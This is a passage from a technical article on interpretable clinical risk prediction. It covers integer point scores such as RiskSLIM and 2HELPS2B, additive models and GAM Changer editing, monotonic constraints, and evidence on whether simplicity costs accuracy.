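Ustun and Rudin compared these shortcuts with their own method, RiskSLIM, on data from 961 breast biopsy patients. Every score could use at most five items, each worth −5 to 5 points. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and the observed rate.

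| Method | Calibration error | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round the coefficients | 10.5% | 0.832 |
| Multiply, then round | 16.2% | 0.846 |
| Give every item 1 point, up or down | 8.5% | 0.842 |
| RiskSLIM | 5.0% | 0.843 |

The AUCs are almost the same, so only the calibration error shows the damage. But calibration error can also mislead on its own. On a dataset about marketing calls, rounding reduced every coefficient to zero, so the score gave everyone a probability of 11.9%. Its calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%, because 11.3% of people had the outcome, but its AUC was 0.5.

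### Searching for the best whole-number score

RiskSLIM searches among whole-number scores directly instead of rounding at the end. For n patients, it looks for the points that

minimise (1/n) × Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items with non-zero points).

Here sᵢ is the total score of patient i, including a constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part is the average logistic loss. A patient with a predicted risk of 16% adds 0.17 to the sum if they stay well and 1.83 if they have the outcome, so confident mistakes add the most. C₀ is the penalty for each item in the model. If C₀ is 0.01, an item is worth including only if it reduces the average loss by more than 0.01. Builders can limit the number of items instead, and can add other rules, such as a required sign or a maximum of two cut-offs for one measurement.

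There are far too many possible scores to check one by one. If a builder chooses six items from 24 and gives each a non-zero whole number between −10 and 10, there are about 8.6 trillion possibilities. The solver (the program that does the search) gets around this by proving that large groups of scores cannot contain the best one:

1. It replaces the loss with a simpler function that never exceeds it. The loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat plane that touches it at one point lies on or below it everywhere else. Several such planes together give a rough outline of the bowl from below.
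2. It temporarily allows fractional points and finds the lowest value that the simpler function, plus the price of the items, can take in some region of possible scores. No whole-number score in that region can do better than this value.
3. If the solution contains a fraction, such as 1.4 points for age, the solver splits the region into one part with at most 1 point for age and another with at least 2. If the solution contains only whole numbers, the solver calculates the true loss there and adds a new plane at that point.
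4. It discards any region whose lowest possible value is worse than that of the best score found so far.

Suppose the best score found so far has a value of 0.300. The solver can then skip a region whose values cannot go below 0.310, even if it contains billions of scores. If the lowest bound among the remaining regions is 0.285, the optimality gap is (0.300 − 0.285)/0.300 = 5%. When the gap reaches zero, the solver has proved that no permitted score has a lower value on the training data.

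In Ustun and Rudin's tests, the solver reached a gap of zero within 20 minutes on two of six datasets. On the hardest, a spam e-mail dataset, the gap was still 27.8%. Even a gap of zero doesn't show whether features the builders never recorded would improve the model, or whether it would work for patients at another hospital.

The optimality gap helps builders tell whether a score is poor because of their rules or because of a bad search. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital asked for a seizure score with at most four items that also met several other requirements. Ustun and Rudin tried six methods based on rounding many regressions, and the best scores that met the requirements had an AUC of about 0.75. The doctors could easily have concluded that their requirements were too strict. Under the same requirements, RiskSLIM found a score with an AUC of 0.801 and an optimality gap of zero.

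FasterRisk is faster but does not provide this proof. It first builds a model with fractional coefficients, adding one feature at a time and normally keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. It then collects other sets of features that fit almost as well. For each set, it tries a range of multipliers, rounds the coefficients one by one while tracking the loss, and keeps the best result. Doubling the six coefficients above gives 2.90, 1.74, 1.66, 0.94, 0.46 and 0.30, which round to 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The first feature now keeps its greater weight and the fourth stays in the score. The program divides the total by 2 before converting it to a probability, so that the doubling does not exaggerate the risks. The clinician doesn't see this division because the table of risks for each total already includes it. The process takes minutes and produces many scores for clinicians to choose from.

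### A seizure score, item by item

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals use it to monitor very ill patients, who often have seizures without visible signs. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to build a score called 2HELPS2B from 5,427 monitoring sessions at three hospitals. About one session in eight included a seizure. The score could use at most six of the 24 candidate variables, and sign constraints kept the points in line with medical knowledge.

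| Finding | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Brief rhythmic discharges (short bursts of regular activity) | 2 |
| Lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity or bilateral independent periodic discharges (three kinds of repeating pattern) | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated abnormal waves) | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
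| "Plus" features (extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern) | 1 |

For example, a patient who had a seizure last year and whose EEG now shows lateralised periodic discharges once a second, with fast activity on top, scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The published risk for 3 points is 50%. If the discharges sped up to 2.5 per second, the score would be 4 and the risk 73%.

The constant in this model is −3, so the formula for the risk is 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)). Its results match the published risks:

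| Score | Formula | Published risk | Sessions with a seizure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.7% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 73% | 71% |

In the formula, each point multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the observed rates, the first two points each multiply the odds by about four, but the next two each multiply them by only a little more than two. This is why the score underestimates the risk at 2 points, where the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from 31% to 37%. A FasterRisk multiplier would not fix this, because it changes the size of the steps but keeps them equal.

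To test the score, Struck and colleagues divided the data into five parts and repeatedly built a score on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The average AUC was 0.819 and the average calibration error was 2.7%. A rounded regression under the same limits had an AUC of 0.821 but a calibration error of 8.9%. The biopsy data showed the same pattern.

Struck and colleagues began simplifying the model before they ran RiskSLIM. They merged variables that carried a similar risk and rarely occurred together, so three EEG patterns share one item. But 44% of patients with lateralised periodic discharges had a seizure, compared with 28% for each of the other two patterns. A doctor who knows this can treat the single point as an underestimate of the risk for patients with lateralised periodic discharges and an overestimate for patients with either of the other patterns.

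### Points and cut-offs in one optimisation

Many hospital scores sort patients into categories that determine what staff do next, rather than giving a probability. The Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, for example, gives points for age, medication, unsteady walking and other risk factors. Fewer than 6 points counts as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and more than 13 as high. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can choose the points and the cut-offs together. It minimises the total penalty for putting patients in the wrong category. The penalty grows with the number of categories between the assigned category and the correct one, and in the falls study it was three times as high for placing someone too low as for placing them too high.

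The builder can add these rules to the same optimisation:

- Sign limits on the points.
- A limit on the number of items.
- Ordering rules. For example, taking two high-risk drugs must earn at least as many points as taking one.
- A minimum distance between cut-offs, so that the middle category can't vanish.
- Limits on error rates and on how far the points may move from those of the existing tool.

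The moderate-risk category needs protection because of how hospitals prevent falls. Nurses give bed alarms or constant monitoring to patients who seem likely to fall. If such a patient doesn't fall, nobody can tell whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues labelled patients as high risk if they fell, and as low risk if they did not fall and had no intensive precautions. They left everyone else out of the training data, which reduced it from 46,991 hospital stays to 8,348. No patient was labelled as moderate risk, so an optimiser free to choose the cut-offs could have eliminated that category.

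In the falls study, the researchers kept the hospital's existing cut-offs and set no limit on the number of items, so the results show only the effect of new points. In stays reserved for testing, the tool rated 48% of patients who fell as high risk, up from 30%, and 84% of low-risk patients as low risk, up from 71%. The AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.94. But the tool still rated 11 of the 88 patients who fell as low risk, as many as before.

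Some of the new points look odd. Altered awareness went from 1 point to 13, the maximum allowed, while a fall in the previous six months went from 5 points to 1. The choice of patients may explain part of this. If nurses give nearly all confused patients a bed alarm, few confused patients can enter the low-risk group, however safe they are, but those who fall always enter the high-risk group. Confusion would then look more dangerous than it is. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues suggest that averaging each patient's assessments over the whole stay may also have caused the large values. The sign and ordering rules could not prevent either problem, because 13 points for confusion breaks neither. A nurse reading the new tool would at least notice the 13 and could ask about it.

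### Additive models

An item such as "aged 60 or over" treats people of 59 and 60 differently and people of 60 and 90 alike. An additive model uses a curve instead:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a shape function, the curve that shows how one feature changes the log-odds. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, and a reader sees it as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

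The explainable boosting machine is a widely used program for fitting such models. Like XGBoost, it adds up many small trees, but at first each tree may use only one feature. The program fits a tiny tree on age to the model's current errors, adds a small fraction of that tree to the model, then does the same for blood pressure and each of the other features, repeating the cycle for thousands of rounds. One age tree might add 0.02 to the log-odds of everyone over 67 and subtract 0.01 from everyone else's. Because all the age trees depend only on age, the program can add them into a single curve. This is impossible in an ordinary boosted model, where one tree may split on stage and then on smoking.

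In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used this kind of model to predict deaths among 14,199 patients with pneumonia. They first fitted the curves for the 46 single features. Then they ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how well each could explain the remaining errors, and kept ten. They repeated the fitting on 100 random samples of the training patients and averaged the results to make the curves steadier. The variation between samples also gives a rough error bar for each part of a curve, which is important where there are few patients. For example, the age curve drops after 100, but its error bars there are wide enough that the true risk could be level.

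A clinician reads a prediction by adding up the heights of the curves. Caruana and colleagues shifted each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients, which makes β₀ the starting point for everyone. For a baseline risk of about 10%, β₀ is −2.2. The age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and every other term is zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever has log-odds of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of 30%. For a 45-year-old with the same fever, the sum is −2.2 − 0.27 + 1 = −1.47, or 19%. This sum is the model's actual calculation, unlike a SHAP account of a black box.

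Terms for pairs of features make the model harder to read. In the pneumonia model, the grid for age and cancer adds the most risk for the youngest cancer patients and less for older ones, while for patients without cancer its contribution rises with age. To see how age affects a cancer patient's predicted risk, a doctor has to add the age curve and the grid together, because either one alone would be misleading.

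Size is a bigger obstacle. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of unplanned readmission within 30 days that uses 3,956 features and has more than 4,000 terms, and no doctor will study them all. For a single patient, the computer can sort the terms by how much each raises or lowers the patient's predicted risk, and they report that often fewer than 100 matter. So a doctor can check one patient's prediction, but reviewing the whole model before a hospital adopts it would take far more work.

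### What the weights don't show

A readable weight describes a pattern in the records, not the effect of changing the feature. One patient in the readmission study had a predicted risk of 93%, and the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including the cancer drugs etoposide and doxorubicin. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. Stopping the drugs would not make the patient safer, because the doses are a sign of advanced cancer. The same caution applies to anything doctors do in response to illness, and such care is why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records.

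A model also divides credit among correlated features arbitrarily. If two columns contain the same information, coefficients of 1 and 0, of 0.5 and 0.5, or of 3 and −2 all produce identical predictions. With 3 and −2, the second column would appear to protect patients. For another patient in the readmission study, the four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months, which added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21. These features count many of the same stays more than once. Their total of 1.11 is more meaningful than any of the four numbers alone, because removing one feature and retraining the model would change the curves of the others.

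In a sparse score, the same problem affects which items appear. From one set of breast biopsy data, Liu and colleagues obtained two scores that agree on four items and their points. The fifth item subtracts 2 points for an oval shape in one score and adds 1 point for an age of at least 45 in the other. The scores had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test patients, which is little reason to prefer either. Clinicians can choose the one that makes more medical sense, but they shouldn't conclude that an item left out of the score is irrelevant. In the seizure data, 19% of patients with a brain tumour had a seizure, well above the average, yet 2HELPS2B has no item for tumours.

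The items and points also don't define the outcome, so a doctor who knows all six items by heart may still be unsure what period a risk of 50% covers. Struck and colleagues' database did not record how long each monitoring session lasted, so their percentages refer to a seizure at some point during monitoring. Ustun and Rudin describe the outcome in the same data as a seizure within the next 24 hours. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator for deciding how long to monitor a patient, gives the same percentages for seizures within 72 hours. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 routine EEGs, although Struck and colleagues had built it only on sessions of at least six hours and advised caution with shorter ones.

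## Do constraints cost accuracy?

A constraint can't improve a model's best possible fit to the training records, because an unconstrained search includes every constrained model, plus others. But in many clinical datasets, any better fit achieved without the constraint doesn't lead to better predictions for new patients. Two closely related lines of research explain why.

### Many models with the same score

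In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict about equally well for new patients from the same population. Which model it returns depends on factors unrelated to medicine, such as the random numbers that training starts from. These models can behave very differently from one another when conditions change.

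D'Amour and colleagues trained a neural network to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using three variants of the network and five random starting points for each. On ordinary test records, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers then moved the entries in the test records to other times of day and deleted blood tests that aren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Neither change should matter much to a patient's real risk, but doctors order extra tests at unusual hours for patients who need close monitoring, so a network can learn to use the timing as a clue. After both changes, the 15 versions did worse and their scores spread further apart. The changes also reversed many of the decisions made by two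 versions that differed only in their random starting point, and the patients affected were mostly different for each version.

If many models are equally accurate, a builder can add a requirement and still find one of them that meets it. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the training data, and the network predicted just as well on ordinary records. They expect constraints not to reduce accuracy "when the main hurdle is underspecification".

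That condition matters because some bad behaviour improves the score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. Ink was associated with cancer in the training photographs, so the best-scoring models had to use it. Forbidding this would lower the score on similar photographs but make the model better for unmarked skin. The same problem arises in the pneumonia records, where asthma appears protective. In both cases, a correct constraint lowers measured accuracy, but the measurement is misleading.

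### Why noise favours simple models

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that are about equally good. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls the collection of such models the Rashomon set. It contains every model f in some family for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that falls inside this set.

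Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that a large set of models that perform about equally well probably includes a simple one. Suppose one good model is a wiggly curve, and the set includes every curve within a certain distance of it. Some of those curves will be smoother, and the smoothest may belong to a simpler family of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noise in the outcomes helps to make the set large. Noise makes the loss vary more from one sample of patients to the next, so complex models do worse on new data. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler family, where a larger share of the models perform close to the best one.

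Correct direction constraints should help when records are few and make little difference when there are many. Suppose that true ten-year survival is 60% at one cancer stage and 57% at the next, and the training data contain 30 patients at each. In more than a third of such samples, the patients at the worse stage will survive more often by chance. An unconstrained model may learn this reversed order. A constrained model can only go as far as treating the two stages as equal, which is closer to the truth. With 3,000 patients at each stage, the reversal happens in only about 1% of samples, so the constraint is rarely needed.

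Rudin limits the argument to tables of data with noisy outcomes. Two patients with the same age, stage and blood results can have different outcomes, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. The simpler family of models must also be able to approximate the complex one, which is much easier if the features are meaningful. Tumour stage, for example, already includes a doctor's judgement, while a single pixel carries almost no information. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that most real tables seem to have large Rashomon sets, but that it is easy to construct cases where the set is extremely small.

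A large set of accurate models makes it likely that some simple model predicts well, but that model may not be the kind a clinician wants, such as one with five items or one in which risk always rises with a particular blood test. Researchers still have to test whether a model with that specific constraint predicts well.

### The prostate cancer experiment

Vallon and colleagues compared models with and without constraints, using the records of 85,432 men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The models used 23 features to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the men were. The researchers set aside 17,087 men for testing. From the rest they drew 300 random training samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 men. They varied the size because, with fewer records, more models fit about equally well. On every sample they trained one XGBoost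 model without constraints and one with the nine directions from their survey of five clinicians.

As the theory predicts, the constrained models did better only with small training sets. Their average AUC was higher with 100 or 200 men, but from 300 men upwards the results for the two kinds of model overlapped. When the researchers trained one model of each kind on all 68,345 available men, both had an AUC of 0.77.

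The models did not become alike, though. Even with all the data, the unconstrained model's predicted survival moved up and down as tumour stage or PSA rose, including at values where there were plenty of patients. Vallon and colleagues measured the difference between the constrained and unconstrained models in three ways:

- the average gap between the two predicted probabilities for the same man
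- the share of pairs, each made up of a man who survived and a man who died, that the two models ranked in opposite orders
- the average difference between the models' SHAP contributions.

All three shrank as the training samples grew, but levelled off above zero. Chance probably explains much of the difference in small samples and less of it in large ones. So a hospital that compared the models by AUC alone would have no reason to prefer either, although its choice would change the risks predicted for individual men.

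The researchers also ran a control in which they reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall as age, stage or PSA rose. These models did worse than the unconstrained ones at every sample size. Boosted trees are therefore not so flexible that they can fit any constraint without losing accuracy. The records clearly contain information about how these features relate to survival, and a model that has to contradict it predicts less accurately. The clinicians' directions did not reduce accuracy, which is some evidence that they were right.

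But this control reverses all nine constraints at once, so it can't show that each direction is correct. If survival falls with age, a model constrained to predict that it rises does best by ignoring age. Reversing all nine constraints is therefore roughly like deleting nine features, including age, which clearly affects whether a man lives another ten years. If the clinicians were wrong about a feature that hardly affects the predictions, the mistake would barely change the AUC. Reversing one constraint at a time would have been more informative.

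*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, the bladder cancer study, reports an average AUC of 0.723 for its constrained boosted model and 0.713 for logistic regression, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The cost of points and short formulas

A direction constraint restricts only whether a boosted model's prediction can rise or fall as a given input increases. A six-item score is far more restricted, so one would expect it to lose more accuracy.

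Constraints slightly reduced the accuracy of the seizure score 2HELPS2B. In a later comparison, researchers trained a neural network, an elastic net (a logistic regression that penalises large coefficients) and RiskSLIM on 60% of a database of 7,716 EEG recordings, and tested them on the other 40%. RiskSLIM produced 2HELPS2B again.

| Model | AUC, test recordings | AUC, simulated use of the first hour only |
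| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Elastic net | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 2HELPS2B | 0.83 | 0.81 |

On the test recordings, 97% of the patients each model rated as low risk had no seizure, and 2HELPS2B rated the largest share of patients as low risk. Its point system does not seem to have reduced accuracy in deciding who can safely come off the monitor.

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used a black box to improve a Cox model, a readable formula that works much like logistic regression but predicts how soon an event will happen. Their data covered 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland, of whom 3.85% had a fall or a related injury within a year. The black box was a random survival forest, a large collection of decision trees, and they used SHAP to find which features it relied on and how. Based on this, they suggested that the Cox model drop 15 of the 59 candidate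 features, use curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and let the effect of age depend on four other features, including stroke and osteoporosis.

These changes raised the concordance index, the equivalent of AUC for the timing of events, from 0.715 to 0.719. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.001 to 0.007, so the gain is probably real but too small to matter to a patient. The researchers who specified the original formula by hand had missed very little that this method could find. The study compared Cox models with and without the forest's suggestions, so it does not show how far a Cox model falls short of the forest itself.

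The suggestions were more useful when Yan and Tsaftaris started with all 409 available features. In this case, making the model sparser improved its predictions. The number of parameters fell from 423 to 129, while the concordance index rose from 0.713 to 0.722 and the calibration slope rose from 0.846 to 0.952. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

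### Where flexible models do better

Hu's *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* cites a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons that found no AUC advantage for machine learning over traditional logistic regression on tables of clinical data. More recent results are more mixed. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports results for logistic regression and CatBoost, a boosting program, on nine datasets for sorting patients into classes. Logistic regression had the higher AUC on four and was at most 0.004 behind on two. On the other three, which concerned covid-19, diabetes and kidney disease, it was behind by 0.05 to 0.06.

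Surgical records show a similar gap. In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), a boosted model with 74 predictors had an AUC of 0.849, while logistic regression and a random forest had AUCs between 0.809 and 0.821. Flexibility alone can't explain the gap, because a random forest is also very flexible. Tuned versions of XGBoost reached only 0.827 and 0.839, so part of the gap depends on the choice of boosting program.

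The 2026 review *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* finds typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosting across published studies. It warns that these figures can't isolate the effect of the model, because the studies also differ in disease, sample size and features.

All these comparisons use plain logistic regression. Rudin considers this too simple and knows of no healthcare model where a straight-line effect of age is appropriate. An additive model might remove much of the difference in accuracy. The comparisons also don't measure how much a direction constraint reduces accuracy, since a builder can add one to a boosted model and keep the model's other advantages.

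Whole health records are a harder test for simple models. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, rebuilt 12 algorithms and compared them on 40 prediction tasks from two hospital databases. A boosted model performed best in every setting. Its features, nearly 6 million in one database and 1.1 million in the other, summarise every code in the records over many different periods. Logistic regression on the same kind of features was always among the bottom three. A boosted model with a small set of clinically chosen features also did much worse than the best model, which is direct evidence that choosing a few meaningful features can reduce accuracy.

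Monotonic constraints would be of limited help with such a model. XGBoost supports them, but no panel of clinicians could choose directions for 6 million features. If they constrained only the familiar features, the model could still learn the forbidden pattern through other features correlated with them.

Other models are pretrained, meaning they learn general patterns from many patients' records before being applied to a particular task. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, most of whom work for the health-records company Epic, pretrained a model called Comet on data from 118 million patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025). Comet simulates a patient's possible futures by predicting one medical event after another. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat the best model trained specifically for each task, whether that was a regression, a boosted model or a neural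 network. It did worse at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), a pretrained model predicted cancer three years ahead better than an XGBoost model did one year ahead, although the XGBoost model used only the patients' recorded conditions.

Pretraining doesn't always win. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces AUCs from a public benchmark called EHRSHOT:

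| Task | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Pretrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of three hospital outcomes | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.824 |
| Average over new diagnoses | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.707 |
| New diagnosis of coeliac disease | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.557 |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 0.689 | 0.637 | 0.718 |

The hospital outcomes are intensive care admission, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. The pretrained model performs much better on these, so a hospital that insisted on logistic regression would get worse predictions. For new diagnoses, logistic regression has the best average performance. One possible reason is that some of these diseases are rare, so there are few cases for learning complicated patterns.

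Hu describes machine learning as clearly superior for images and free text. This fits the theory, because the outcomes are less noisy and the raw inputs mean little on their own. The same is probably true of waveforms such as EEG traces. All three models in the EEG comparison worked from named findings that specialists had already identified in the traces, so the comparison doesn't contradict this. A network trained on the raw traces might find patterns that have no name. Hospitals could also use a network to identify the findings and a score to add up the points, but then only the second step would be readable.

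### What equal AUCs can hide

Most of this evidence is about how well models rank patients by risk. According to Hu, 56 of the 71 studies behind the 2019 analysis did not report calibration. A constraint could leave the overall AUC almost unchanged and still make the predicted risks badly wrong for a small group of patients.

Suppose a group makes up 2% of patients and has the outcome about as often as everyone else. About 4% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC would then include a member of the group. If a constraint caused the model to rank one in ten of these pairs wrongly instead of correctly, the AUC would fall by just 0.004, the same amount that Yan and Tsaftaris gained. The error could be as serious for these patients as it was for those with low potassium in the earlier example.

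Lending data show that constraints can harm a model's predicted probabilities more than its ranking of cases by risk. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* measured the ranking with AUC and the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). On data about Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, with 41 of 64 features constrained, the AUC fell by an average of 2.4% of its value, while the Brier score got worse by 12.9%. On a set of more than 800,000 loans with three constrained features, neither changed by more than 0.2%. A dataset of German borrowers with only 700 training records showed no clear gain or loss. The effect seems to depend on the number of constraints and how well they match reality, as well as on the amount of data.

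The prostate cancer study doesn't show whether its constraints did similar hidden harm. Vallon and colleagues measured only AUC and average precision, which both depend only on how a model ranks patients, and they left the effects on subgroups to future work. They also excluded men who were alive at their last contact if it came less than ten years after treatment, but kept men who died within the ten years. This makes death look more common than it was, so both models would tend to predict too many deaths. Their matching AUCs of 0.77 would not reveal this calibration problem.

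## Can doctors find and remove dangerous patterns in a readable model?

AUC and calibration compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so neither exposes a misleading pattern in the records. Someone has to read the model to find one. The best-known case dates from the mid-1990s, when a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home.

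Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models in that project. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable if–then rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld this care from people who needed it.

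The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they shelved the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. The regression model also had a negative coefficient for asthma, but anyone could see it and change it to zero or a positive number.

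### The same problem twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues used one of this project's datasets to build the additive pneumonia model described earlier, which has 46 features. They trained it on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died, and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here.

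Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs, deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Because each term averages zero, deleting one doesn't shift the predictions as a whole. Neither repair necessarily gives asthmatic patients the correct risk. The paper reports no trial of a repaired model, so it shows that people can find and change such a pattern, but not that patients benefit.

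The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the cause, and would edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, analysed pneumonia records from 1989. The odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. These effects were nearly the same whichever algorithm was used, so the logistic regression of the 1990s probably contained all three. People had chosen that model because they could read it, yet they missed the chest pain effect, which was larger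 than the asthma effect that made the case famous. That oversight weakens the case for relying on readability alone.

Reading the curves also exposed faults in the data. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever prepared the data had entered every normal rate as 0. If a hospital entered a true rate of 75, the model would have no data near that rate on which to base its prediction. Testing the model on more records from the same source would not reveal the problem, because those records would be coded the same way.

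### Editing a curve by hand

Doctors who find a bad pattern usually can't write the code to change it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit an additive model in a web browser. The user opens a curve, selects part of it, and can then drag that part up or down, replace it with a straight line, flatten it to the height of one of its ends, set it to zero, or force it to rise or fall steadily.

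The tool that makes a curve rise steadily changes it as little as possible. Suppose the curve assigns 0.9 to 300 children with one temperature and 0.7 to 100 children with a slightly higher one. The tool replaces both values with their weighted average, (0.9 × 300 + 0.7 × 100)/400 = 0.85, and does not change the parts that already rise.

Two physicians on the research team used GAM Changer on two models. One used the records of 26,564 children to predict whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other was an additive model of the pneumonia data. These are some of their edits:

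| Model and feature | What the curve showed | Edit | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis: temperature | A peak in risk near 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | No physiological reason why 96°F should be worse than 95°F |
| Sepsis: temperature | A dip at 103–104°F | Flattened | Doctors may delay treatment while they see whether the fever responds to drugs |
| Sepsis: systolic blood pressure | Risk falls at very low pressures | Held at a high level | A missed case is worse than a false alarm |
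| Pneumonia: age | Risk drops after 100 | Held level | No robust evidence that the drop is real |
| Pneumonia: asthma | Asthma lowers risk | Set to zero | Asthmatic patients probably received earlier and more intensive care |

Medical knowledge also helped the team keep a real pattern. The sepsis curve for breathing rate has a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. The physician kept it instead of straightening it because many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

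The blood pressure edit depends more on a value judgement than on physiology. Wang and colleagues think the lowest readings are mostly measurement errors, but the physician still wanted the model to assign them a high risk. For prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger, they would edit in the opposite direction. So two careful doctors could agree on the medical facts and still edit the same curve differently.

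As safeguards, the program recalculates accuracy after each edit, both for everyone and for the patients affected, and shows how those patients differ from the rest. It also keeps a history in which users can record their reasons and undo changes. Levelling the risk curve after age 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, and women were over-represented among the 28. The model then misclassified two more survivors as deaths, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) found the same drop in risk after 100 in XGBoost and random forest models, where it is harder to detect.

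These safeguards can catch an accidental edit or one that makes the model much less accurate for one group, but they can't establish that an edit is medically right, because they measure accuracy on records that contain the same treatment effects the doctors are trying to remove. Wang and colleagues treat this accuracy as secondary and say that an edited model has to be shown to work in its intended use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there.

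They also watched seven data scientists use the program on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to edit. The model gave a lower score to applicants with almost no debt, and one of the suggested tasks was to raise that score. Five participants thought the low score made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised it anyway, for different reasons. Another left it alone, and another wanted to consult a finance expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

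### Four hours with 85 risk functions

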